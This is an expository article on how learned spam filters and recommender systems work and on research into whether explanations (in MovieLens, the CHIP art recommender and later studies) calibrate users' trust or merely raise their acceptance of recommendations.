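# Explanation, trust and control in learned spam filters and recommender systems

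## How learned filters and recommenders work, and what trusting one means

Spam filters and recommender systems are programs that determine which messages, films, products or posts a person sees. A spam filter sorts incoming mail into wanted and unwanted, and moves the unwanted mail to a junk folder. A recommender system predicts what a particular user will like or do, and uses those predictions to pick and order items from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Recommenders produce the row of suggested books in an online shop and the order of videos on YouTube.

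Most of these programs learn from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Users supply the examples by marking, rating, clicking or watching to the end, and the program infers a rule for what counts as spam to one person or what that person will enjoy. A filter that works this way is a learned filter. If its user can correct it, and each correction changes what it does next, it is also a trainable filter. Learning suits the program to its user but makes it hard to check, because the rule used for one person's account may exist nowhere else, and no one has read it. The user usually gets the decision without the reasons. Researchers have therefore asked whether people trust such programs, whether they have grounds to, and what changes when the program gives an explanation.

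### How the programs learn

Suppose a spam filter's user has marked 40 messages as spam and kept 200. The word "refinance" occurs in 15 of the spam messages and one of the kept messages, while "agenda" occurs in 30 of the kept messages and no spam. The filter counts each word in a new message as evidence for or against it, then adds up the evidence. A Bayesian filter, the classic design, does this by combining probabilities. If the total passes a threshold, the message goes to the junk folder. If the user moves it back to the inbox, the counts change, which may change the next decision. The reasons for a decision by a filter this simple are the few words that weighed most.

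Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008), in *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance of a content-based art recommender*, distinguish three types of user profile in recommenders: those based on the features of items, those based on similarities between users, and hybrids of the two.

A content-based recommender chooses items by their features. For example, a library catalogue might record the author, genre, setting and length of each novel. If a reader gives high marks to detective stories set in Scandinavia and low marks to romances, the program turns those marks into weights on the features and looks for unread books that score well. Its recommendations are easy to explain because a suggested book shares features, such as genre and setting, with books the reader liked. However, the method can use only the features in the catalogue. Cramer and colleagues point out that people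 may choose a painting for emotional or aesthetic reasons, while a program more easily uses what experts have recorded about it, such as the artist, style and technique.

Collaborative filtering needs no catalogue, only other people's ratings. Suppose Anna has not seen a certain film and three other viewers have. Their past ratings agree with hers to degrees of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, where 1 is perfect agreement, and they gave the film 5, 4 and 1 stars. The program weights each rating by the agreement:

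(0.9 × 5 + 0.8 × 4 + 0.3 × 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.3) = 8.0 / 2.0 = 4.0

The recommender predicts that Anna would give the film four stars. It recommends the film because people who agreed with her before liked it, and its calculation doesn't use the plot, the director or the jokes.

The ranker behind a short-video feed is typically a large neural network, a program whose training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until its predictions fit past behaviour. It represents each user and each video as a long list of numbers that nobody chose or named, and no single number stands for "likes cooking". When a viewer opens the app, the network combines these lists with the clips just watched, the time of day and many other signals, and computes a score for each candidate clip through many layers of arithmetic. The effect of each signal depends on all the others, so a late hour may raise a clip's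 score for one viewer and lower it for another. An engineer who printed every number would still not have an explanation to show the viewer. A second program can produce a short list of factors that approximates the ranker's behaviour around one decision, but this summary has errors of its own.

Many recommenders look like black boxes to users. The survey *Visualization for Recommendation Explainability* (2023) gives this as the reason for adding explanations, which should help users form an accurate mental model of how the system behaves. A user with a wrong idea of how the program learns may give it the wrong feedback, as Cramer and colleagues note, and so make it worse.

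### Trust, reliance and acceptance

The standard vocabulary for trust in machines comes from research on pilots, drivers and plant operators. Lee and See (2004) reviewed that research in *Trust in Automation* and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of leaving the job to the machine. Other researchers had defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself. Lee and See argue that those definitions confuse trust with other things that make people act, such as workload, lack of time and confidence in their own ability. In one study they cite, a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

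Relying on an email filter is different from trusting it, so the number of people who use a filter measures reliance but is weak evidence of trust. An employee whose company filters mail on its own server relies on the filter every day, whatever she thinks of it. Her colleague may think highly of the same filter and still search the junk folder each evening, because losing one contract would cost too much.

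Acceptance is the willingness to use a system or follow one of its recommendations, and it differs from trust. A viewer may accept a suggested film because the poster looks good and have no opinion of the recommender. Cramer and colleagues distinguished trust from acceptance when they tested an art recommender on 60 people.

Trust in an automated system is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capability and can lead to overreliance, which means following the output when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Distrust falls short of the system's capability and leads people to give up useful help. Lee and See also describe paper mill operators who rejected automatic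 controllers and lost some of the benefit.

Lee and See add two refinements that suit filters well. Resolution is how precisely a user's trust reflects differences in capability. It is poor if the user trusts a filter that errs once in a thousand messages about as much as one that errs once in twenty. Specificity is how far trust depends on the particular function and time. A user might sensibly trust a filter with lottery frauds but not with newsletters, and trust it less in the weeks after spammers change their wording. Being suspicious of automation does not necessarily make trust better calibrated. In an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, which Lee and See report, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures when its reliability was constant, against 18.7 per cent for those who scored low, a result that surprised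 the field.

According to Lee and See, trust in automation can rest on its performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). Users of a spam filter can partly judge its performance, seldom know its process, and can usually take its purpose for granted, since the provider also wants the spam gone. A recommender's purpose is less certain. A shop wants to sell, a feed's operator may earn money from the time people spend on it, and neither goal is identical to the user's.

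Calibration also requires some measure of how good the system is. For a filter, one could in principle ask the recipient which of a thousand messages were wanted and count the errors. Recommendations often have no such set of right answers to check against. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) address this problem for large language models, the programs behind chatbots. They assess how well supported a recommendation is, separately from whether it is correct, whether the user trusts it and how confident the model claims to be. Their test repeats the same question, reorders or rewords the options, makes the situation more specific, and finally moves to a related one. A recommendation that flips when the question is repeated or reworded gets no warrant, and one that holds up at every step gets the strongest grade. On 100 choices between two options, higher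 grades were associated with greater agreement among independent human judges for all seven models tested, and the association was significant for six. Vardi and Sedoc accept that this evidence is indirect, because warrant itself cannot be observed. The method also requires someone who can put the altered question to the system, and the ordinary user of a feed cannot re-run a past ranking with one fact changed.

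### Kinds and aims of explanation

The word "explanation" covers at least four things that a screen might show. The first is a reason for a single decision, such as "Hidden because it links to an address on a blocklist" (a shared list of senders, addresses or links that many filters use). The second is a description of the whole system, such as a help page stating that a feed ranks posts by predicted viewing time. This applies to every post, so it doesn't explain why a particular one came top. The third is a display of the user's profile, which lists what the program has inferred about them. One wrong entry may account for months of odd suggestions. The fourth is a statement of certainty, such as "82 per cent sure". It gives no reason, but it can help users calibrate their trust if suggestions with that label turn out right about 82 times in 100.

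The reason given for a single decision may also be false. In *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, Balog and Radlinski (2020) distinguish an honest account of the mechanism that produced a suggestion (a faithful explanation) from a justification, which is a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with the mechanism. Tintarev and Masthoff, in *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems*, give an example that fits Anna's case: "It is a funny comedy" may help her decide even if the program used only other viewers' ratings and had no information about humour.

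Whether that is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Tintarev and Masthoff list seven aims, and Balog and Radlinski describe this list as canonical in the field. The wordings on the right are illustrations.

| Aim | What the explanation should do | What a film site might display |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works | "Viewers whose ratings match yours gave this four stars" |
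| Scrutability | Let the user tell the system that it is wrong | "Your profile lists war films. Remove?" |
| Trust | Raise the user's confidence in the system | "Your last ten ratings were within half a star of our predictions" |
| Effectiveness | Help the user decide well | "Slow and talkative; you disliked two films like it" |
| Persuasiveness | Get the user to try or buy | "The comedy everyone is talking about" |
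| Efficiency | Help the user decide faster | "Like last night's film, but shorter" |
| Satisfaction | Make the site easier or more pleasant to use | A row of stars in place of a paragraph |

Persuading a user can conflict with helping the user decide well. Tintarev and Masthoff measure an explanation's effectiveness by having the user rate a film after reading the explanation and again after watching the film. The smaller the gap between the two ratings, the more effective the explanation. Suppose "the comedy everyone is talking about" leads Anna to expect five stars, and she gives the film two after watching it. The explanation persuaded her to watch, but it raised her expectations three stars too high. "Slow and talkative" would have led her to expect two stars and choose something else, which would have been a better decision for her but a lost viewing for the site. This conflict has also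 occurred in practice. Gedikli and colleagues recount a finding by Bilgic and Mooney that explanations showing the ratings of similar users promote an item well but make its true quality harder to judge.

Balog and Radlinski had crowd workers recommend films to other people and write explanations with one of the seven aims in mind. The recipients' scores for the different aims correlated strongly. Explanations that people found satisfying tended to score well on other aims too, though scrutability was less closely related to the others. But the recipients scored their impressions of the explanation when they saw the recommendation. Someone whom an explanation has just misled will report that it helped, and will find out that the film differs from what they were led to expect only after watching it. The correlations therefore don't rule out the conflict in Anna's case.

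Tintarev and Masthoff observe that transparency may raise or lower trust, depending on how much confidence users have in the workings they are shown. If the system works poorly, a good explanation should lower trust, so that trust is calibrated to the system's quality. An explanation also doesn't give users control, which is the power to change what the system does next. Anna may learn exactly why a film was recommended but have no button for objecting to it. Jannach, Jugovac and Nunes (2019) remark that users often have very limited means of correcting a recommender's suggestions.

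### Why a filter's mistakes are harder to notice

People come to trust automation largely by watching it work. According to Lee and See, people check a system less often once they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing even while the system makes occasional errors. This depends heavily on whether they can see the errors. When a device highlights possible targets, the operator can still see the raw scene and compare it with the highlights. When automation carries out the action itself, as a pump controller does, the operator can observe its behaviour only while relying on it.

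Lee and See do not discuss spam filters, but the same reasoning applies, and the problem is worse with filters. Users notice spam that reaches the inbox right away, and it annoys them. They can easily miss a false positive, a wanted message treated as spam, because the filter hides the message that would reveal the mistake. Suppose that in one week a filter lets through six pieces of spam and hides four wanted messages. A user who never opens the junk folder sees only the six pieces of spam and may reasonably conclude that the filter should be stricter. Making it stricter will tend to hide more wanted mail. A trainable filter can't learn from these hidden errors, because it learns only from corrections and users don't correct errors they haven't seen. Marking suspect messages and leaving them in the inbox avoids most of these problems, but makes the inbox fuller.

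Users can see and reject a recommender's bad suggestions, but they cannot see what it omits. If it never lists a film that Anna would have loved, she is as unaware of the mistake as she would be if a spam filter had hidden an email she wanted. A post that a feed ranks nine-hundredth is in effect hidden too, and there is no junk folder where she could look for it. The more a recommender decides by leaving things out, the more it resembles a spam filter in this respect.

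We can therefore ask three questions about any such system. Did its users trust it, judging by what they believed as well as what they used? Did it serve them well enough to warrant that trust? Could a user have found out whether that trust was warranted from what was on the screen, with the effort an ordinary person can spare? The last question is hardest when several learned systems affect the same person, such as a ranking program and the pricing programs of the sellers it ranks, because the buyer sees only a list of products and their prices. These programs may come to work against the buyer as if they had an agreement, even though they have none and exchange no messages, which economists call tacit collusion.

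## MovieLens: explanations that inform and explanations that persuade

MovieLens is a free website that recommends films to its members based on their ratings. Researchers at the University of Minnesota have run it since the late 1990s as both a working service and a place for experiments. It grew out of a system for Usenet, the discussion network that preceded web forums. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) described how readers could use other people's opinions to find articles they would like in a huge stream of postings. MovieLens did the same for films. Its operators had no films to sell, which made it a good place to test whether an explanation helps people choose or only makes them more willing to accept the program's suggestions.

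### One prediction, three explanations

The calculation in the previous section predicted four stars for Anna from the ratings of three members with similar past ratings, usually called neighbours. It took their degrees of agreement with Anna as given and assumed that everyone uses the stars in the same way. A working recommender has to compute the agreement and correct for differences in how members use the stars.

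Suppose Anna rates four films 5, 4, 2 and 1 stars, and Ben rates the same films 4, 5, 2 and 1. Each averages 3, so Anna's ratings differ from her average by +2, +1, −1 and −2, and Ben's differ from his by +1, +2, −1 and −2. Multiplying the two differences for each film and adding the results gives 2 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 9. Perfect agreement would have given 10, so their correlation, which measures how closely they agree, is 9 divided by 10, or 0.9. Four films are too few for a reliable figure. If Ben had given the first film two stars instead of four, the correlation would be only about 0.53.

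People also differ in how generously they rate. Five stars from someone who usually gives four means less than five stars from someone who usually gives two. Recommenders usually correct for this by averaging how far each neighbour's rating of the film is above or below that neighbour's own average rating, then adding the result to Anna's average.

| Neighbour | Agreement with Anna | Usual rating | Rating of this film | Difference | Agreement × difference |
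|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.9 | 4.0 | 5 | +1.0 | +0.9 |
| Carla | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4 | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Dev | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1 | −2.0 | −0.6 |

The last column adds up to 0.7. Dividing that by the total agreement, 2.0, gives 0.35. Anna's usual rating is 3.4 stars, so the prediction is 3.4 + 0.35 = 3.75, a little below the four stars from the simpler calculation.

MovieLens could explain this prediction in several ways. It could show a histogram of the neighbours' ratings, in which two people gave the film four or five stars and one gave it one or two. It could report the accuracy of its past predictions for Anna: "Our predictions for you have been within half a star 80 per cent of the time." Or it could refer to a film she likes: "You gave five stars to a similar comedy."

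The histogram comes closest to the calculation, since it shows the ratings that went into it, but it doesn't show who gave them. Suppose Ben and Dev swap ratings, so that Ben, who agrees with Anna most, gives the film one star and Dev gives it five. The prediction falls from 3.75 to 2.55, but the histogram stays the same, so Anna cannot tell from it whether the one-star rating came from the person who agrees with her most.

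The record of past accuracy helps Anna decide how much weight to give any prediction, as calibrated trust requires, though it contains nothing about this film. The program worked from similarities between people, so the comparison with a comedy she liked is only a plausible justification. The comparison would be a faithful explanation if the program had worked from similarities between films, as some collaborative filters do.

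### Which explanations made people want to watch

Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl (2000), in *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations*, showed MovieLens users 21 such displays and asked, for each one, how likely they would be to see the film. A histogram of neighbours' ratings that grouped the good ratings together and the bad ratings together scored highest. The system's record of past accuracy scored almost as high. The film's average rating among all users scored lowest. Several displays with more statistical detail, such as the neighbours' average correlation with the user, scored lower than no explanation.

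The detailed displays did poorly. A correlation coefficient describes the program's calculation more closely than a pair of bars does, but few film-goers know how to interpret one. A designer who wanted only to disclose as much of the calculation as possible would have chosen some of the least convincing displays in the study.

However, this part of the study measured only people's stated intention to watch a film, and nobody went on to watch it. The ranking therefore shows which displays made people more inclined to say yes, but not whether that was the right choice. Stated intention also does not measure trust, which Cramer and colleagues later measured separately from acceptance in their art recommender.

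Herlocker and his co-authors were aware of this gap and ran a field trial on the live site to test whether explanations helped members choose films more accurately. Members liked the explanations, but the trial was inconclusive on whether they chose better with them. Film-goers also read reviews, watch trailers and talk to friends, so it is hard to isolate a website's effect on their choices. The best-known study in favour of explaining recommendations therefore has a clear result only on willingness to watch, not on the quality of the choice.

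### Rating an item before and after

Bilgic and Mooney (2005), in *Explaining Recommendations*, used a more direct test. Readers rated a book from the explanation alone, without seeing its title or author, and rated it again after learning about the book itself. Tintarev and Masthoff use the same before-and-after comparison to measure effectiveness.

Bilgic and Mooney compared three kinds of explanation: a histogram of neighbours' ratings, a list of keywords from the book that matched the reader's tastes, and a list of the reader's own earlier ratings that had most influenced the recommendation. The histogram, which had done best in the MovieLens comparison, led readers to overestimate the books. With the other two, readers' first ratings were closer to their later ones. Bilgic and Mooney called the histogram's effect promotion and argued that a recommender should aim instead for satisfaction,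 meaning that users judge accurately how much they will like an item. One weakness is that readers gave the second rating after reading the book's Amazon page, not the book itself, so that rating was only a better-informed forecast.

A histogram of neighbours' ratings might lead users to overestimate an item, because a recommender picks items that neighbours rated highly and so nearly every recommended item has a favourable histogram. The bars would look much the same for any other book on the list, even though they look like evidence about this book in particular.

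Such a display can raise uptake while making choices worse. Suppose Anna would give four films 5, 4, 2 and 1 stars after watching them, and she watches any film she expects to deserve at least four stars. Three displays lead her to expect different ratings.

| Display | Stars she expects | Average overestimate | Average size of error | Films she watches | Films she watches and likes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
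| Flattering | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2 |
| Uninformative | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Informative | 4, 4, 2, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

The flattering display scores much higher on the MovieLens study's measure because Anna accepts all four films, but she enjoys only two of them. With the informative display, she accepts only those two. A display that makes people accept more recommendations may therefore leave their judgment no better, or make it worse. Finding out requires a second rating, collected after people have tried the item. Fluent explanations written by a language model should be tested the same way.

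The average overestimate is not a sufficient measure either. With the uninformative display, Anna expects three stars from every film and her errors cancel out, so the average overestimate is zero even though she has learned nothing from the display. A proper test must also measure the size of the errors or the correlation between the first and second ratings. The purpose of the choice matters too. If Anna has time for only one film tonight, the flattering display does little harm, because she would like both films it gives five stars.

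Sharma and Cosley (2013), in *Do Social Explanations Work?*, repeated the two-stage test with participants actually listening to the music they rated in the second stage. They chose music because people can hear three songs in minutes, rather than the two hours a film takes. The 237 participants, all university students and staff, saw the names and pictures of artists they did not know, each with one of five explanations drawn from Facebook: how many users in total liked the artist, how many friends did, the name of a random friend who did, the name of a close friend who did, or a close friend's name with a count. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to check out the artist. At least three days later, 175 of them returned, listened to songs by some of the same artists without seeing the explanations, and rated the music.

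In the first stage, a close friend's name with a count scored highest, averaging 2.71, and a random friend's name scored lowest, averaging 2.08. The differences between the five explanations were statistically significant but small compared with the variation in the ratings, whose standard deviations ranged from 2.4 to 2.9. People's answers came mostly from their own expectations about the artist. A friend's name could also backfire when the participant did not know or share that friend's taste.

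The differences between explanations did not carry over to the second stage, when participants gave ratings after listening, and the likelihood ratings had little correlation with how much people liked the music. Sharma and Cosley concluded that the explanations were persuasive but not very informative. They chose the artists for listening at random, including ones that participants had said they would ignore. This removed a common source of error, since people don't usually find out whether they would have liked a recommendation they rejected. The study had no condition without an explanation, so it compares kinds of social explanation and cannot show the effect of adding one. Participants also had very little to go on beyond a name and a picture, and might have predicted their enjoyment better with more information.

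### Ratings that move towards the prediction

The display may also influence the second rating. Cosley and colleagues studied this in *Is seeing believing?* (2003) by having users rate items while the screen showed a predicted rating, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. Users tended to rate towards the prediction, whether or not it was accurate. The rating scale mattered much less, since users rated fairly consistently across different scales.

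A more reassuring result from the same study is that users can detect a system that manipulates its predictions. People who have seen a film can compare the prediction with their own memory of it, but they have much less to compare it with when they are deciding whether to watch a film for the first time.

It is debatable how long the effect lasts. Sharma and Cosley, one of whom led the earlier study, thought it was probably short-lived and arose because users saw the prediction while rating. They therefore put several days between the two stages of their own study and hid the explanations in the second. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019) describe a similar distortion in ratings that people give after consuming an item. They say the distorted ratings contaminate the data the recommender later learns from, and they compare ways of displaying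 ratings to find one that reduces the bias.

This contamination can make a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose Anna watches the film and would give it three stars on her own, but she sees the program's prediction of 3.75 on the screen and gives it 3.5. The program's error was really 0.75 stars, but it is recorded as 0.25. If the site advertises how often its predictions come within half a star, it will count this one as a success. The past-accuracy display, one of the two most persuasive in the study of 2000, therefore uses figures that the site's own predictions may have inflated. The site could avoid the problem by asking for the rating before showing the prediction.

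### What viewers know that the recommender does not

Recommendations can also inform the people who accept them. In a field experiment on MovieLens, Aridor, Gonçalves and Kluver asked members what they expected of films they had not seen. Recommendations changed those expectations, which in turn explained what members watched. They reduced uncertainty most for the films members were least sure about, and led members to look for more information. Accepting a recommendation after learning more about a film is a different kind of decision from accepting it because of a bar chart. However, the experiment tested recommendations, not explanations of them.

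How much a display can improve viewers' expectations depends on how accurate those expectations already are. *The MovieLens Beliefs Dataset* (2024) contains members' opinions of films they had not yet watched. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used it to compare members' forecasts with the recommender's. They treat a rating as the sum of four parts: the film's general appeal, how generously the member rates, the match between member and film, and chance circumstances of the viewing, such as mood and company. No forecast can capture the last part. A recommender with millions of ratings can estimate the first two well, but a member may know things about the match that the site has no record of, such as that the trailer didn't interest her.

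Members gave 26,020 forecasts between March 2023 and May 2024, and in 551 cases the same member rated the film at least a day later. The members' forecasts had a correlation of 0.69 with these later ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for newer recommenders that Chen and colleagues trained on the site's data. The members' forecasts were off by 0.61 stars on average, and those of the most accurate program by 0.72. When a member later rated two films differently, the member's forecasts had ranked them correctly 72 per cent of the time. MovieLens's predictions had done so 56 per cent of the time, only slightly better than chance. The rate for the trained recommenders was 64 to 67 per cent, which was not clearly different from the members' rate.

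These 551 cases are a small and selected group, since people mostly watch films they expect to like. A member who has forecast four stars may also feel some pull to give four stars. Chen and colleagues checked for this using films that members had rated years before and then reported as unseen, so the forecast could not have affected the rating. The correlation between forecast and rating was still 0.67.

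If the result holds more widely, a display that draws viewers towards the program's number may be replacing a better forecast with a worse one. The two forecasts are most useful together. When Chen and colleagues added the member's forecast to all the information the programs had used, the mean squared error (the average of the squared errors) fell by 26 per cent. A useful explanation would therefore give the viewer information to combine with her own view and help her judge when to defer to the program. The programs did at least as well as the members on old films with very many ratings, so the number of ratings behind a prediction is a useful cue. Viewers seem to give this number little weight. Coba, Zanker and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Users' Perception of Collaborative Explanation Styles*, varied the rating summaries shown beside items and found that people favoured a higher average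 over a larger number of ratings.

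## An art recommender with and without reasons

The MovieLens studies measured whether explanations make people want to watch a film. Cramer and colleagues also measured whether explanations make people trust the program itself. They tested CHIP (Cultural Heritage Information Personalisation), a content-based recommender for the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam, with and without explanations. People who saw explanations accepted more of its recommendations but did not trust it significantly more.

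### Three versions of CHIP

The museum's experts had labelled each artwork with properties such as its artist, place, period, theme and technique. Users gave artworks one to three stars, and CHIP recommended other works that shared properties with the ones they rated highly. The plain version gave no explanation. In the "why" version, a link under each recommended work opened a list of the properties it shared with works the user had liked. The "sure" version instead showed a percentage for the program's confidence that the work would interest the user.

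Each participant used one version to choose six artworks for a short presentation about their taste in art. They thought aloud while choosing, then filled in a questionnaire and gave an interview. The trust score was the average of their ratings, on a seven-point scale, of ten statements such as "I can depend on the system" and "The system is deceptive" (scored in reverse).

Cramer and colleagues measured acceptance of the recommendations by counting how many of the six chosen works CHIP had recommended. To measure acceptance of the system as a whole, they offered participants an imaginary free print from a part of the collection they had not seen. Participants could look through a catalogue for two minutes and pick a work themselves, or have CHIP propose three works to choose from. The four middle rows of the table give medians.

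| | Plain | "Why" | "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 19 | 19 |
| Recommended works among the six chosen | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Perceived competence (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Intention to use CHIP again (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| Would let CHIP propose the print | 11 of 22 | 10 of 19 | 11 of 19 |

The only significant difference in the table is that the "why" group chose more recommended works than the plain group (p = 0.013, one-tailed test). Eight weeks later, 53 of the 60 participants answered a follow-up questionnaire, and their opinions of CHIP had hardly changed.

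The "why" group also said they understood CHIP better, and a higher share of their interview statements about how it works was correct. However, among the 21 people whose answers the researchers scored, those who thought they understood CHIP well understood it no better than the others (the correlation was 0.005). People's sense of understanding is therefore poor evidence that an explanation has informed them.

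The way the researchers excluded participants weakens the result for acceptance. They left 22 of the original 82 participants out of the statistics. Some of these had received no recommendations or had not noticed them, and others had technical problems. In the "why" group, the researchers also left out anyone who had never opened an explanation. People who click on "why" may be more interested in recommendations to begin with, and the plain version had no such link to screen out less interested participants.

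The "sure" group's median was also two recommended works, but the group did not differ significantly from the plain group (p = 0.271). Cramer and colleagues compared both groups with the plain group but not with each other, so the experiment doesn't show that reasons work better than percentages.

### What users made of the percentages

In the interviews, seven participants said that the percentages did not match their own interest. One liked a work shown with 8 per cent certainty and disliked one shown with 27 per cent. The figures stayed below 50 per cent for most of a typical session because CHIP had few ratings to learn from. One participant felt the low figures made it look as if the program had no idea what they liked. Another was glad to know that CHIP was uncertain and was not pushing its recommendations.

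Some participants were less inclined to trust CHIP when they saw how unsure it was. That may have been the right response to a program that had just started learning. Average trust is therefore a poor measure of whether showing the percentages helped. A better test would check whether people trusted the 80 per cent recommendations more than the 20 per cent ones, and whether that was justified.

Four participants said the percentages also changed how they rated. One of them rated every recommendation he disliked to push CHIP's certainty above 50 per cent. Cramer and colleagues suggest using words such as "very sure" instead of numbers.

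Displays of uncertainty can confuse professionals too. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tested a program that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need. Nurses and shift planners often misread the ranges around the forecasts, and seeing the ranges made them less confident in their decisions.

### Why acceptance can rise without trust

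A reason such as "musical instruments" may make the user look again at the one picture it concerns and like it more, but it gives her little idea of how good the next recommendation will be. Cramer and colleagues think the reasons helped in this way with individual works. Whether people wanted to use CHIP again depended more on whether they felt they needed help. Participants who said they trusted CHIP still preferred to choose for themselves.

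A reason may also increase acceptance without informing anyone. *From latent factors to language* (2025) cites the "because effect", a finding in psychology that people comply with a request more often when it comes with a reason, even a trivial one. The task may have added to this effect, since participants had to present their taste to others and the "why" list gave them something to say about a picture. The researchers tested neither possibility. But people who felt they understood CHIP better did not accept more of its recommendations, which suggests that the reasons changed how people saw the pictures more than how they saw the program.

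A small change in opinion can also produce a large change in acceptance. Suppose a user accepts any work she would score at least 7 out of 10, and she would score five recommended works 7.2, 6.8, 5, 4 and 3. She accepts only the first. If reasons add 0.3 to each score, she accepts the first two, so the number of works she accepts doubles while her average score rises only from 5.2 to 5.5.

Cramer and colleagues suggest that trust may not have risen because the reasons exposed CHIP's limitations. Participants often liked a picture for its colours, its sense of movement or a family memory, and the experts' labels left most of this out. Some did not know what a "militia painting" was, while an art expert found the labels too simple. These disappointments could have cancelled out any gain in trust. Cramer and colleagues doubt that this was the main cause, because the "why" group did not rate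 CHIP as less competent. But gains and losses could have cancelled out in the competence ratings too. If so, trust scores should have varied more in the "why" group, but readers cannot check this because the paper gives only the median for each group.

They also suggest that trust matters less when users can judge a picture at sight and a bad recommendation does them no harm. *Trust Me on This* (2026) reports a similar result. Naming the sources of an AI system's answers raised trust on factual and technical questions, but people largely ignored the sources on subjective ones.

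The evidence on stakes is mixed. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), participants in a simulated loan-approval task rated their trust at 2.98 on average without explanations and 4.22 with interactive ones. The nurses and planners in the study by Rollwagen and colleagues liked the explanations of scheduling advice, but the explanations did not significantly change whether they accepted the advice. No real loans or wards depended on the answers in either study, so neither shows what happens when a mistake has consequences.

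The groups may have been too small to detect an effect of reasons on trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, pooled 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 between explainability and trust. If reasons raised trust by as much as that correlation implies, the "why" group would have scored about 0.4 points higher than the plain group. The medians differed by 0.5. An experiment of this size would detect a true difference of 0.4 points only about a third of the time, by a rough calculation from the spread of the trust scores.

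A correlation between understanding and trust doesn't show that adding explanations raises trust, so the true effect may be smaller than it suggests. People who felt they understood CHIP trusted it more, yet giving people reasons did not significantly raise trust. The most serious objection is that the groups were so small that the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

### Whether reasons help people judge the program

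In *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence*, Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008) used data from the same experiment to check whether people's opinions of CHIP matched how well it had worked out their interests.

The researchers treated the reasons participants gave for liking the six works they chose as a list of their real interests, and compared it with the properties in CHIP's profile of them. Suppose a participant names eight interests, and the profile contains 20 properties, two of which match. Precision is the share of the profile's properties that are right, 2/20 or 0.10. Recall is the share of the participant's interests that appear in the profile, 2/8 or 0.25. Both scores understate CHIP's performance, because six pictures don't reveal all of a person's interests, but the scores can still be compared between participants.

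In the "why" group, people tended to rate CHIP as more competent when its recall was higher (a correlation of 0.52). The correlation was weaker in the "sure" group (0.27) and near zero in the plain group (0.04). Cramer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasons helped people match their opinion of the program to its competence, which calibrated trust requires.

This is the experiment's best argument for explanations, but the evidence for it is weak. The "why" group had only 17 people in this analysis, and the correlation was the only significant one of nine. Nine independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 37 per cent of the time. Chance could also easily produce a gap as large as that between 0.52 and 0.04 in groups this small. Precision had no significant relation to perceived competence in any group.

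Cramer and colleagues had expected explanations to improve the profiles too, by helping users spot and correct mistakes. Instead, median precision was lower in the "why" group (0.07) than in the plain group (0.18). Users could see that a property was wrong or missing, but they could respond only by rating whole artworks. Some who liked Asian art rated it lower than they thought it deserved because they did not want CHIP to recommend only Asian art. Cramer and colleagues suspect that others gave high ratings to works with properties missing from their profile, and so added irrelevant ones as well.

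### Explaining a good algorithm and a poor one

CHIP used only one recommendation method, so the experiment could not show whether the effect of an explanation depends on how good the recommendations are. *The Effect of Explanations and Algorithmic Accuracy on Visual Recommender Systems* (Dominguez, Messina and colleagues, 2019) compared two algorithms that recommended paintings from an online art shop. Both looked for paintings similar to ones the user had liked. One used 4,096 numbers from a neural network, which mean nothing to a viewer. The other used seven visual features, such as brightness, saturation and sharpness. The neural network method was more accurate but harder to explain.

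The researchers recruited 121 participants online, and each rated ten recommendations from both algorithms. One group saw no explanations. A second group saw, beside each recommendation, the three most similar paintings they had liked. For the visual-features algorithm, a third group saw a bar chart of the features and the single most similar painting. For the neural network, this group saw the three most similar paintings, because the network's numbers would have made no sense in a chart. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I trusted the recommendations made" from 0 to 100.

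| Explanation | Trust, neural network | Trust, visual features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 63.7 | 5.6 |
| Three similar paintings | 75.9 | 62.7 | 13.2 |
| Bar chart (visual features only) | 77.7 | 55.4 | 22.3 |

Trust in the two algorithms differed significantly only in the two groups that saw explanations. The bar chart made the weaker algorithm easier to understand. People's average agreement that they knew why it had chosen the paintings was 70 with the chart and 51 without an explanation. But they still found its choices much less relevant than the neural network's, and rightly had little trust in them.

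This may help explain the result for CHIP. If explanations raise trust in a good recommender and lower it in a poor one, they may have little effect on trust in a middling one such as CHIP, whose competence participants rated at 4.07 out of 7 on average.

However, Dominguez and colleagues tested the difference between the algorithms separately in each group and did not test whether the gap grew. Trust in the same algorithm did not differ significantly between the groups. They may have missed real differences, because they report a threshold of 0.0017 for these comparisons, while the correction they describe (0.05 divided by three) gives 0.017. They also asked about trust in the recommendations, not in the system as a whole, so their measure is closer to acceptance than CHIP's trust score was.

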